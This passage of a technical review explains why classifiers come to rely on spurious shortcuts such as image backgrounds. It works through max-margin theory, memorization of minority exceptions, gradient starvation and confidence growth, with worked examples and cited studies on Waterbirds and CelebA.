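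Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found the same contrast in simulations. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of their training examples and was five times as large as the stable feature. Without noise features, the classifier first relied on the shortcut and later moved to the stable feature, so it classified new minority examples correctly. When they added noise that differed between examples, the classifier reached zero training loss by memorizing the minority examples and failed on new ones. They also proved a version of this result for linear models in the limit of many examples. They concluded that a shortcut does not necessarily cause poor generalization by itself, but does when combined with memorization.

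### The theorem of Puli and colleagues

Private coordinates are an idealization, since real details overlap between images. Puli and colleagues replaced them with random noise. In their linear task, every input consists of the shortcut, of size B, the stable feature, which equals the label, and d - 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a classifier can use one example's noise to change that example's margin with little effect on the others. The squared length of a noise vector is about d, so d takes the place of s².

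Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of them on which the shortcut disagrees with the label. Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ for which the following conditions are sufficient:

- n is larger than N₀;
- k is at least 1 and less than n/10;
- d is at least C₁ k log(3n);
- B is greater than C₂ √(d/k).

Then, with probability at least 1 - 1/(3n) over the choice of training data, the maximum-margin separator gives the shortcut a larger contribution than the stable feature. The margin of a new minority example is the stable contribution minus the shortcut's, plus noise that is as likely to be positive as negative. The average margin is therefore negative, and accuracy on new minority examples is below 50%. The minority training examples have positive margins, so their noise contribution must be larger than the gap between the shortcut and stable contributions.

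The proof compares the norms of two kinds of separator. For the first kind, Puli and colleagues construct one that gives the stable feature no weight at all. It has a shortcut weight of about 1/B, and its noise weights are a small multiple γ of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise vector is part of that sum, so its margin rises by about γd. A majority example's vector is not, and the sum changes its margin only by a random amount of about γ√(kd). For a fixed number of exceptions, the margin gained on them grows as d, while the margin lost on the majority grows only as √d. In high enough dimensions, a γ of about 2/d therefore raises every minority margin by 2 and barely disturbs the rest. The squared norm is about

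1/B² + 4k/d,

which is the cost of the private-coordinate solution with s² = d and no weight on the stable feature.

The other half of the proof shows that any separator relying at least as much on the stable feature must be longer. A separator gives every training example a margin of at least 1, so it also gives their average, after multiplication by the labels, a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues average all k minority examples with 9k majority examples. In this average the stable feature is 1 and the shortcut is 0.8B, and the noise has mostly canceled out, leaving a vector of length about √(d/(10k)). If the shortcut contributes no more than the stable feature, the two together contribute at most 1.8 times the stable weight. The squared norm must then be at least about

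1 / (1.8² + d/(10k)),

which is close to 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The condition on B keeps the cost of the shortcut weight, 1/B², to about 2k/d, so the constructed separator costs about 6k/d in total and is shorter.

This argument does not require overparameterization. A linear model is overparameterized when it has more weights than training examples, and it can then generally fit any labels using noise alone. Puli and colleagues' Corollary 1 covers models with fewer weights than examples, which could not memorize the whole training set. These models only need to memorize the k exceptions, because the shortcut classifies the other examples correctly.

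The corollary establishes this in principle, but its constants are very large. To allow for random fluctuations, the proof lowers its estimate for the second kind of separator from 10k/d to about 6.7k/d, close to the 6k/d of the first. Because this gap is small, the proof works only if the fluctuations are tiny, which pushes C₁ above five million. For a model with fewer weights than examples, the training set would need more than 100 million examples before the corollary covered even one exception. These numbers probably reflect the method of proof more than the conditions under which shortcuts win. In the private-coordinate example, the shortcut's contribution overtakes the stable feature's once s² is slightly more than 4k.

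### The linear experiment

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples from this task, with d = 300 and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training set but only 10% of the time in the test set. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and the model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have scored 100%.

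Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed. Because the noise is normally distributed, we can estimate each feature's contribution from these two figures. In units of the standard deviation of the noise's contribution, the stable feature contributed about 0.4 and the shortcut about 0.9. The model had learned the stable feature but relied more than twice as much on the shortcut. The noise it had memorized was also large enough to cause many errors, even in the majority groups.

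The experiment shows that ordinary training can drive the loss almost to zero and still leave a model with 300 weights, trained on 1,000 examples, dependent on a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maximum-margin direction causes this dependence. With about 100 exceptions, C₁ would require d to exceed four billion, so the theorem does not apply. The private-coordinate formula with s² = 300 and k = 100 gives a shortcut contribution of 0.43 and a stable contribution of 0.57, and a model with these contributions would classify new minority examples correctly. Memorization should be even harder in the experiment, because 1,000 noise vectors can't all be perpendicular in 298 dimensions.

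A likely explanation is that the weights were still far from the maximum-margin direction. This is plausible even at a very low loss because the weights converge to that direction slowly, and the choice of optimizer may also have mattered. When Puli and colleagues reduced d to 200, the trained model reached 100% test accuracy, although it still gave the shortcut a positive weight. They use this run to point out that a nonzero weight on the shortcut doesn't imply errors, which depend on how the shortcut's contribution compares with the stable feature's.

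In their preprint, Puli and colleagues conclude that a bias toward the maximum margin "is unsuitable" for tasks with a perfect stable feature. In the published abstract, they write that it "may be unsuitable", which fits the evidence better.

### What overparameterization adds

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa and colleagues had already attributed reliance on shortcuts to a preference for small norms, but in their theory the stable feature is unreliable and the model is very large. Their experiments varied the size of the model under reweighted training, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

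| Dataset | Worst-group test error of the best small model | Worst-group test error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The CelebA models were ResNet-10 networks of different widths. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network. Larger models had lower average error on all three datasets.

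The small models could not memorize the minority examples, and reweighting increased the loss from errors on those examples, so the models could reach a low loss only by using the stable feature. The large models could fit all the training examples, and once the data are separable, reweighting no longer affects the limiting direction. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. With an exponential loss, this is equivalent to lowering the waterbird's margin by log 62, or about 4.1. That shift matters early in training, but its effect on the direction fades as the margins grow without limit.

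Sagawa and colleagues used the synthetic data to test why larger models had higher worst-group error. When they replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Increasing model size also stopped raising this error when the groups were balanced, or when the shortcut was noisy enough compared with the stable feature.

Their theorem explains the pattern by counting the examples a separator must memorize. The stable feature equals the label plus normal noise with variance at least 1, so a classifier that uses only this feature gets at least 16% of examples wrong. The shortcut has very little noise, and majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1. A separator based on the shortcut has to memorize only the minority examples, and its squared norm grows in proportion to their number. One based on the stable feature has to memorize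 a constant fraction of the whole training set, which is more than 300 times as many examples in this setting. When there are enough noise features to memorize with, the maximum-margin separator has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The theorem also shows that with no noise features, reweighted training has a worst-group error below one quarter for the same group proportions, provided that the stable feature's variance is 1 and the shortcut is noiseless.

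| | Stable feature | Exceptions to the shortcut | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Determines the label, but larger samples take a larger norm to fit | Few enough to fit with a much smaller norm than the whole dataset | Not restricted |
| Puli and colleagues | Equals the label in every example | Fewer than 10% of examples, and far fewer than the number of noise features | May have fewer weights than examples |
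| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy, with at least 16% errors on its own | At most one example in 2,001 | Many more weights than examples |

The results of Puli and colleagues and those of Sagawa and colleagues are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues show that overparameterization undoes the benefit of reweighting, but they don't show that models need to be overparameterized to rely on a shortcut. In their experiments, training without reweighting gave poor worst-group error at every model size. That alone doesn't confirm Puli and colleagues' account, because the smaller models could not separate the training data and so had no maximum-margin solution to approach. They may have used the shortcut simply because it helped them predict the majority. Similarly, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for models that predict a number, some reliance on a spurious feature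 can improve predictions on data like the training data.

### Removing majority examples

If a separator based on the stable feature has a large norm because many majority examples have to be memorized, deleting most of those examples should reduce its norm and make training more likely to favor it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about 11% for both.

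The private-coordinate example reproduces this effect once the majority examples also have private coordinates. With B = 10, s² = 300, 20 minority examples and 180 majority examples, the shortcut contributes 0.63 and the stable feature 0.20, so an unseen minority example has margin -0.43. With 20 examples of each kind, the shortcut agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so it contributes zero, and unseen examples of both kinds have margin 0.12. This margin is positive but small, because the separator still memorizes a good deal. Duplicating the minority examples wouldn't have the same effect, because copies add no new constraints.

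### Which assumptions fit real images

The assumption of a perfect stable feature holds only approximately for Waterbirds and CelebA. A person can usually recognize a waterbird by its body, but a network has to extract the body from the pixels, and its internal features may represent some birds poorly. The stable feature available to the last layer is then noisy, or at least harder to use for some examples than for others, which brings the problem closer to the settings of Sagawa and of Nagarajan and their colleagues. CelebA also contains wrong labels. Puli and colleagues trained a model on equally sized groups, which removed the shortcut, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%. Among the remaining errors, they found many blond people labeled as not blond.

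Noisy labels and features affect what a better training method could achieve. If some training examples contradict the stable feature, any classifier that fits them all has to memorize something. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that in one simple setting, no learning rule that fits the training data perfectly, even with an arbitrarily small margin, produces a classifier whose behavior is stable across groups. They obtain a stable classifier in the same setting by giving up the perfect fit. Their impossibility result cannot hold in Puli and colleagues' task, where the stable feature alone fits every training example with the same margin. There, a loss that favors equal margins could in principle find the right separator and still classify every training example correctly.

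## Why the shortcut is learned first and fades slowly

In the four-point dataset, the maximum-margin separator gives the shortcut no weight. Gradient descent starts in a very different direction and approaches that separator only as training time goes to infinity. A model trained for a realistic time can therefore rely on a shortcut that would fade with more training.

### The path on the four-point dataset

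As before, a is the stable feature's contribution to every margin, and u = Bb is the amount that a shortcut of size B adds to majority margins and subtracts from minority margins. Let p be the share of majority examples. If the loss is e^(-margin), averaged over the training set, and the steps are infinitely small, the two contributions grow at these rates:

stable feature: e^(-a) × [p e^(-u) + (1-p) e^u]

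shortcut: B² e^(-a) × [p e^(-u) - (1-p) e^u].

The size B enters twice because a larger feature produces a larger gradient on its weight and also contributes more for a given weight. When all weights are zero, the stable feature's contribution grows at rate 1 and the shortcut's at rate B²(2p - 1). With a correlation of 90% (p = 0.9), the shortcut's contribution therefore starts out growing 0.8B² times as fast, or 80 times as fast for B = 10. Cross-entropy halves both initial rates, so their ratio is the same.

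This head start soon ends. As u rises, the majority examples gain margin and pull less, while the minority examples lose margin and pull harder. The two pulls on the shortcut cancel when p e^(-u) = (1-p) e^u, which gives

u = ½ ln(p/(1-p)).

For p = 0.9, this value is 1.10. With B = 10, the shortcut has almost reached it by the time the stable feature contributes 0.05. From then on, the stable feature's contribution, a, grows at the rate 0.6e^(-a), so a is very nearly ln(1 + 0.6t), where t is the number of steps times the step size.

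| Time t | Stable feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Shortcut divided by stable | Margin of a minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.10 | 2.3 | -0.63 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 4.11 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 7.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 12.21 |

The model misclassifies the minority examples until about t = 3.3 and classifies them correctly afterwards. The ratio in the fourth column still matters for new examples in which the stable feature is weak, such as a bird half hidden by reeds. If the stable feature has a fifth of its usual strength and the shortcut points the wrong way, the prediction becomes correct at about t = 400. At a tenth of the usual strength, it takes until about t = 98,000, because relative reliance on the shortcut fades only as 1/log t.

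In this setting, all the growth in the logits after the first moments of training comes from the stable feature. Longer training and larger logits reduce shortcut errors, and stopping early would preserve them. This goes against the simple explanation that growing logits make a model depend on shortcuts.

The shortcut's size, B, and its correlation with the label, set by p, have separate effects. For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly. At time t, the majority margin is ln(1 + 2pt) and the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1-p)t). The model therefore never misclassifies a minority example, yet the shortcut's contribution approaches ½ ln(p/(1-p)). A larger B makes the model learn the shortcut sooner, but only p determines how much of the shortcut's contribution remains.

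With cross-entropy, the shortcut overshoots at first. u climbs to about 2.1 while the stable feature still contributes almost nothing, then falls toward 1.10 as the stable feature grows. The peak is close to ln 9 ≈ 2.2, the value for a calibrated classifier that uses only the background. Minority examples stay misclassified until about t = 10, three times as long as under the exponential loss.

### Statistical skew

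Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure a statistical skew, because it comes from how often each kind of example occurs. The geometric skew, by contrast, comes from how hard the examples are to fit. Their theorem covers datasets with many stable features, provided that these features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. That condition rules out a geometric skew, so the maximum-margin separator ignores the shortcut. For exponential loss, infinitely small steps and initial weights of zero, the shortcut's contribution divided by the stable features' is, up to constant factors and once t is large, at most

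ln(p/(1-p)) / ln(1 + t)

and at least

ln[(c + p) / (c + √(p(1-p)))] / (M ln(1 + t)).

Here M is the largest margin that the maximum-margin separator gives any training example, and c = 2(2M - 1)/B². Both bounds are zero when p is one half and grow with the correlation. The upper bound holds because the shortcut's contribution starts below the resting point found above, ½ ln(p/(1-p)), and can never cross it, while the stable features' contribution grows as log t.

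To test the idea on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues had to create a statistical skew without a geometric one. For the control dataset, they took a set of images and made copies in which the shortcut agreed with the label and copies in which it disagreed. For the skewed dataset, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one, which leaves the maximum-margin separator unchanged.

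Nagarajan and colleagues ran the comparison on two tasks. In the first, a fully connected network sorted MNIST digits into two classes, and the shortcut was an extra image channel that was entirely on or entirely off. In the second, a ResNet classified CIFAR-10 images, and the shortcut was a colored line. In both tasks, the network trained on duplicates was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than the control network. Both networks saw the same distinct images, so the difference came only from how often the images appeared. On CIFAR-10, however, even the control network was not fully robust, so they suspect there are further causes specific to neural networks.

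The effect also appeared outside image classification, in a task that predicted obesity from personal habits. Public transport use was made a shortcut, and majority examples were duplicated until they formed 75% or 85% of the data. A linear classifier trained for 10,000 epochs, far longer than it needed to fit the data, lost its reliance on the shortcut very slowly, and more slowly when the majority share was 85%.

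Oversampling the minority examples until the groups are balanced removes a statistical skew completely, because p becomes one half and the shortcut has no early advantage. It does not remove a geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights that speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin direction. This helps only if that direction is good. Puli and colleagues found that in an 800-dimensional version of their linear task, a tiny penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, while larger penalties made it worse than no penalty.

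### When the model can memorize the exceptions

In the four-point dataset, only the minority examples push the shortcut weight down. Once that weight settles, they also supply half of the remaining gradient toward the stable feature, although they are only a tenth of the data. Both effects weaken if the model can raise the minority examples' margins by memorizing them.

The private coordinates from the previous section make it possible to calculate how much. Let k again be the number of exceptions and s the size of each private coordinate. While the pulls on the shortcut balance, the memorized contribution q grows s²/(2k) times as fast as the stable feature's. The minority margin is now a - u + q, so the balance shifts to

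u = ½ ln(p/(1-p)) + q/2.

Every unit of memorization thus lets the shortcut grow by half a unit. In the long run, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable feature's approaches s²/(4k), which matches the maximum-margin solution for large B. The table shows when the model begins to classify new minority examples correctly, for 100 exceptions among 1,000 training examples.

| Squared size of the private coordinates, s² | Long-run ratio of shortcut to stable feature | Time until new minority examples are classified correctly |
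|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 29 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 2,100 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 400 or more | 1 or more | never |

In practice, therefore, a shortcut that eventually fades is not sharply different from one that persists forever. As s² rises from 300 to 400, the limit changes from somewhat favorable to somewhat unfavorable, but the waiting time grows from thousands to infinity. Any training run of ordinary length would fail at s² = 360, as it does at 400.

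This calculation only partly explains the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues. With s² set to 300 to match their 300 dimensions, the calculation predicts that errors on new minority examples stop when the training loss reaches about 0.0003, but their model was still failing on such examples at a far lower loss.

### Gradient starvation

Under cross-entropy, each example pulls on the weights with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives its true class. If that probability is 0.99, the strength is 0.01, regardless of which feature produced the probability. A feature learned early can therefore leave little gradient for learning other features, an effect called gradient starvation.

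In the four-point dataset, the stable feature's growth rate under cross-entropy is 0.5 at the start, but only about 0.18 once the shortcut has been learned. If one example in a hundred were an exception, instead of one in ten, the second rate would drop to about 0.02. With no exceptions, the two features' contributions would keep their initial ratio however long training lasted.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one hidden layer and a class whose examples all contain one feature, while only a fraction λ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. The second feature receives gradient only from the examples that contain it, where the first feature has already lowered the loss.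 Under some assumptions about the starting weights, they proved that the logit produced by the second feature alone is at most λ times the logit produced by the first.

If λ is 0.1 and the network has reached 99.99% confidence on the whole class, its confidence on an example with only the second feature is at most 72%. The bound still allows the network to learn the second feature, since that feature's logit can keep growing with the first. But 99% confidence on the second feature alone requires the first feature's logit to be at least 46, which takes on the order of 10²⁰ steps when logits grow as log t.

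Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. It classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than guessing. The shapes of the animals were still visible in training, yet the network had not learned to use them. But the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to the path training took or the solution it was approaching. Brightness predicted every training label, so a maximum-margin separator would also have relied on it.

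In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a general theory. Their introductory example is a two-dimensional task whose two classes form interlocking curves. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could fit through a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and the Adam optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

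The theory assumes two classes and a very wide network, whose outputs are almost linear in its weights throughout training. It defines features through a singular value decomposition of the matrix of output gradients, with each row multiplied by the example's label. Each feature is a direction in weight space, perpendicular to the others, with a strength (its singular value) and a set of numbers for how much it appears in each example. One feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength reduces the trained model's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features of different strengths that are weakly coupled, meaning that each belongs mostly to its own example or block of examples and appears only slightly in the other feature's examples.

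Puli and colleagues object that this assumption fails in their linear task. If each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, different training examples must be nearly perpendicular. But with B = 10, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus a random noise term that is positive for about half of such pairs. This overlap is substantial even relative to the examples' squared length of about 400. The objection also applies beyond this task, because a shortcut is useful only if many examples share it.

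That objection applies to the proof but not to the mechanism, since the stable feature's growth rate also falls in the four-point dataset, where the examples overlap even more. A more serious limitation is that the theorem only compares the optimum of a loss with weight decay at different feature strengths. It shows that a stronger competitor lowers the final response to a feature, but not by how much, or how long a model without weight decay would take to catch up. Pezeshki and colleagues used the theory to derive a remedy called spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues found that it works in the linear task, even though the theory does not apply there.

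### Which features come first

In the four-point dataset, the shortcut starts out ahead of the stable feature when B²(2p - 1) exceeds 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar condition for wide networks. If the shortcut's strength times (2p - 1) exceeds the stable feature's strength, then for an initial period the expected margin is positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example. During that period, an example's loss indicates whether its background is typical but gives little information about whether its bird is hard to recognize.

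They don't define the two strengths for real images, so the condition can't be checked on Waterbirds. Instead, they trained a ResNet-50 on it and recorded the average logits for landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The logits for the background converged much faster than those for the bird. Bird and background agree in this group, so the measurement shows which feature the network learned first but not which one it would follow if the two conflicted.

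Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, did test conflicts between features. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in training) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from two features and varied the two properties separately, making a feature more available by multiplying its size. To measure shortcut bias, they compared how much a trained model relied on the more available feature with how much the statistically optimal classifier did. They needed this baseline because neither feature predicted the label perfectly, so even the optimal classifier made some use of the shortcut.

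When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. The bias also appeared in images where the shortcut set the color of a circle and the other feature set the color of a square. A ResNet-18 favored the circle when it was larger, even if the square predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks learn them so readily.

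Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the 80-fold head start in the four-point dataset. The likely reason is that the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. Cross-entropy then has a minimum at finite weights, and for a linear model that minimum is close to the optimal classifier, so feature size affects how fast training reaches it but not where training ends. With a hidden layer of nonlinear units, the bias remained after training. In Hermann and colleagues' analysis of very wide two-layer networks, availability bias is likewise absent when the units are linear and present when they are ReLUs, the most common nonlinear kind. Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate than the experiments suggest, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with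 its correlation to the label.

Puli and colleagues point out that simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first, describes the start of training but does not explain why a more predictive feature fails to take over later. They trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples of their task, this time with 100 dimensions, and its test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 epochs. Based on the linear calculation above, we would expect an early recovery, because about 300 exceptions are too many to memorize with so little noise. Something about the nonlinear network must have kept the shortcut dominant.

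Two theoretical papers from 2026 address nonlinear networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies a two-layer ReLU network. The true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear function can compute, while the shortcut is linear. Under stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, the shortcut competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it. In the four-point dataset, by contrast, the stable feature eventually dominates.

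*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* also finds that shortcuts have an initial advantage, because training first learns the features that explain the most variance. But in its model, the long-run outcome depends on how random the training steps are. Gradient descent on the full dataset favors shortcuts, while small random batches favor the correct features. The two results come from different models, so they don't formally contradict each other, but they leave open whether the noise in ordinary training helps a network abandon a shortcut.

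## How growing logits turn shortcut errors into near-certain predictions

A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets every minority example wrong. Under cross-entropy training, its confidence settles at the shortcut's reliability, because larger logits would increase the loss on the minority examples in the training set. Confidence can approach certainty only once the training data are separable.

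### The most confidence a shortcut can justify

Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the training examples. The classifier outputs v when the shortcut indicates class +1 and -v when it indicates class -1. Majority examples then have margin v and minority examples have margin -v, so the average cross-entropy is

p log(1 + e^(-v)) + (1-p) log(1 + e^v).

The classifier's confidence is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(-v)), and the derivative of the loss with respect to v simplifies to σ(v) - p. Raising v lowers the loss as long as the confidence is below p, and increases it afterwards. The best logit is therefore

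v = ln(p/(1-p)),

which gives a confidence of exactly p. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time supports a logit of 2.20 and 90% confidence, however long training lasts. The average loss at that point is 0.33. At a logit of 10 it would be 1.00, almost all of it from the one example in ten that the shortcut gets wrong.

In real datasets, each value of the shortcut can have its own logit, and the limit is then the frequency of the most common label at that value. The table's last column uses the test-set counts from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025).

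| Shortcut value | Most common training label | Confidence limit | Logit gap | Frequency of that label in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land (Waterbirds) | Landbird | 98.4% | 4.1 | 78% |
| Water (Waterbirds) | Waterbird | 85.2% | 1.7 | 22% |
| Man (CelebA) | Non-blond | 98.0% | 3.9 | 98% |
| Woman (CelebA) | Non-blond | 75.8% | 1.1 | 80% |

Even the highest of these limits allows one error in 63 predictions, far more than the one in 22,000 that a logit gap of 10 implies.

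The four-point dataset has the same kind of limit, even though its classifier also learns the stable feature. A minority example has margin a - u, where a is the stable feature's contribution and u is the shortcut's, so confidence in the wrong class depends on u - a. If u - a reached ln(p/(1-p)), the minority examples would lower the shortcut weight at least as fast as the majority examples raised it, while a kept growing, so u - a would fall. With p = 0.9 and infinitely small training steps from zero weights, the classifier's confidence in the wrong class never exceeds 90% on a minority example.

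### How separable data remove the limit

A shortcut's logit can grow past the limit if the shortcut has no exceptions in the training set. Then p is 1, ln(p/(1-p)) is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the logit grows. The cat and dog pictures that differed in brightness had such a shortcut.

The other way is to memorize the exceptions. If memorization adds enough to their margins, the exceptions no longer limit the shortcut's contribution, and all parts of the solution can grow together. Memorization doesn't raise the margin of a new minority example, so that margin, a - u, becomes increasingly negative if the shortcut outweighs the stable feature. In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, training loss on minority examples approached zero, but test loss ended up higher on minority examples than on majority examples.

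Bayat and colleagues say that such a classifier makes confident predictions on new inputs, but their theorem determines only the predicted labels. The confidence depends on how large the weights have grown.

Real networks often fit minority training examples without learning to recognize new ones. Delzer and Bender found that many of their classifiers had perfect accuracy on minority groups in training but poor accuracy in testing. When the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness, some classifiers got nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorization to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority examples but have little effect on it for majority examples.

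*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looked for memorized images by blurring the Waterbirds training set and recording how often the blur changed the predictions of a fully trained ResNet-50. The blur covered about a tenth of the image's width, enough to remove fine detail but not the overall colors.

| Group | Training predictions changed by blurring | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
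| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% |

Kumar concludes that the network classifies majority images by a shared rule but fits minority images individually, which makes its predictions on them fragile. The blur test alone doesn't establish this, because blurring also hides the bird's shape while leaving the background recognizable. A network that used both shape and background would change its predictions on the same two groups without having memorized anything. The low test accuracy on waterbirds on land is better evidence, because Kumar reports that minority and majority images could no longer be told apart by their training loss. The experiment covers a single training run on one dataset.

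### The same error at a larger scale

In the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions, the maximum-margin separator gives every training example in both groups a margin of 1 and an unseen minority example a margin of -0.57. If we ignore the remaining changes in direction, further training multiplies both margins by the same growing factor.

| Scale | Confidence in the right class, majority example | Confidence in the wrong class, unseen minority example | Loss on the minority example |
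|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.997 | 5.67 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99999 | 11.33 |

At scale 1, the classifier gets the minority example wrong, but with low confidence. At scale 10, it assigns the right class a probability of about one in 290. Because the scale grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching scale 10 takes about the square of the number of steps needed to reach scale 5, ignoring constants.

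If the separator had used only the stable feature, the unseen minority example would have had margin 1, and the same logit growth would have pushed the predicted probability of the correct label close to 1.

### Ranking and calibration

The minority error has lower confidence than the correct majority prediction in every row of the table. With two classes, scaling the logits can't change the order of confidence among inputs, because an input with margin m at scale 1 has confidence σ(s|m|) at scale s, which increases with |m| for any positive s.

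A confidence threshold can use this order to separate the two examples, but the right threshold depends on the scale. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the majority prediction and rejects the minority error only at scales between 2.2 and 3.9. At smaller scales it rejects both, and at larger scales it accepts both. At scale 10, a threshold of 0.999 would work. Jones and colleagues note that the trade-off between abstaining more often and being right more often depends only on the ranking of confidences, so rescaling the logits of a two-class model leaves the whole trade-off curve unchanged. (This assumes exact arithmetic, since a computer eventually rounds both probabilities to 1.)

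Scaling up the logits can worsen calibration even though it leaves accuracy unchanged. If new data contain equal numbers of these majority and minority examples, the classifier is right half the time at every scale, but its average confidence rises from 0.68 at scale 1 to 0.998 at scale 10. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a suitable constant after training, can reverse this growth.

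Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, make the same distinction for cross-entropy as a whole by splitting the loss on new data into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best adjustment of the model's probabilities, and calibration error is the loss that adjustment would remove. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimized neither. Multiplying a two-class model's logits by a positive constant leaves refinement error unchanged, because an adjustment can undo the multiplication.

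With more than two classes, changing the scale of the logits can change which images have the highest confidence. Suppose one image's top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 10, and another image's top logit exceeds both of the others by 1.2. At scale 1, the first image has the higher confidence, 0.73 against 0.62. At scale 10, the second does, with 0.99999 against 0.99995. The order changes because confidence depends on all the competing classes at small scales but mostly on the closest competitor at large ones.

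A fixed ranking by confidence may not help identify errors. When the private-coordinate example has only one exception, the unseen minority margin is -0.95. This is so close in size to the majority margin of 1 that a little variation between images would mix errors and correct predictions in the ranking. Errors are harder to recognize by their confidence when exceptions are rarer in training.

Within the minority group, correct predictions can even be less confident than errors. With 20 exceptions, the stable feature adds 0.217 to the margin and the shortcut subtracts 0.783. If the stable feature in a new minority example is r times as strong as in training, the margin is 0.217r - 0.783. The prediction is correct when r exceeds 3.6, but it is more confident than the typical error only when r exceeds 6.2. When r is between these values, raising the confidence threshold rejects the correct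 prediction before the typical error. Rescaling the logits cannot fix this, because the order depends on the relative weights of the two features.

### What early stopping can and cannot fix

If growing logits ruin calibration, stopping training early might preserve it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that it does in a setting with noisy labels. Their inputs x follow a normal distribution, and a true weight vector w* determines how likely each label is:

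Pr(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-y x·w*)).

Even the best classifier makes errors here, because the labels are partly random. The inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so a linear model can almost surely separate the training set, random labels included. Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. This is stricter than the usual definition of calibration, because the model's probability has to be right for each input, not just on average over inputs with the same confidence.

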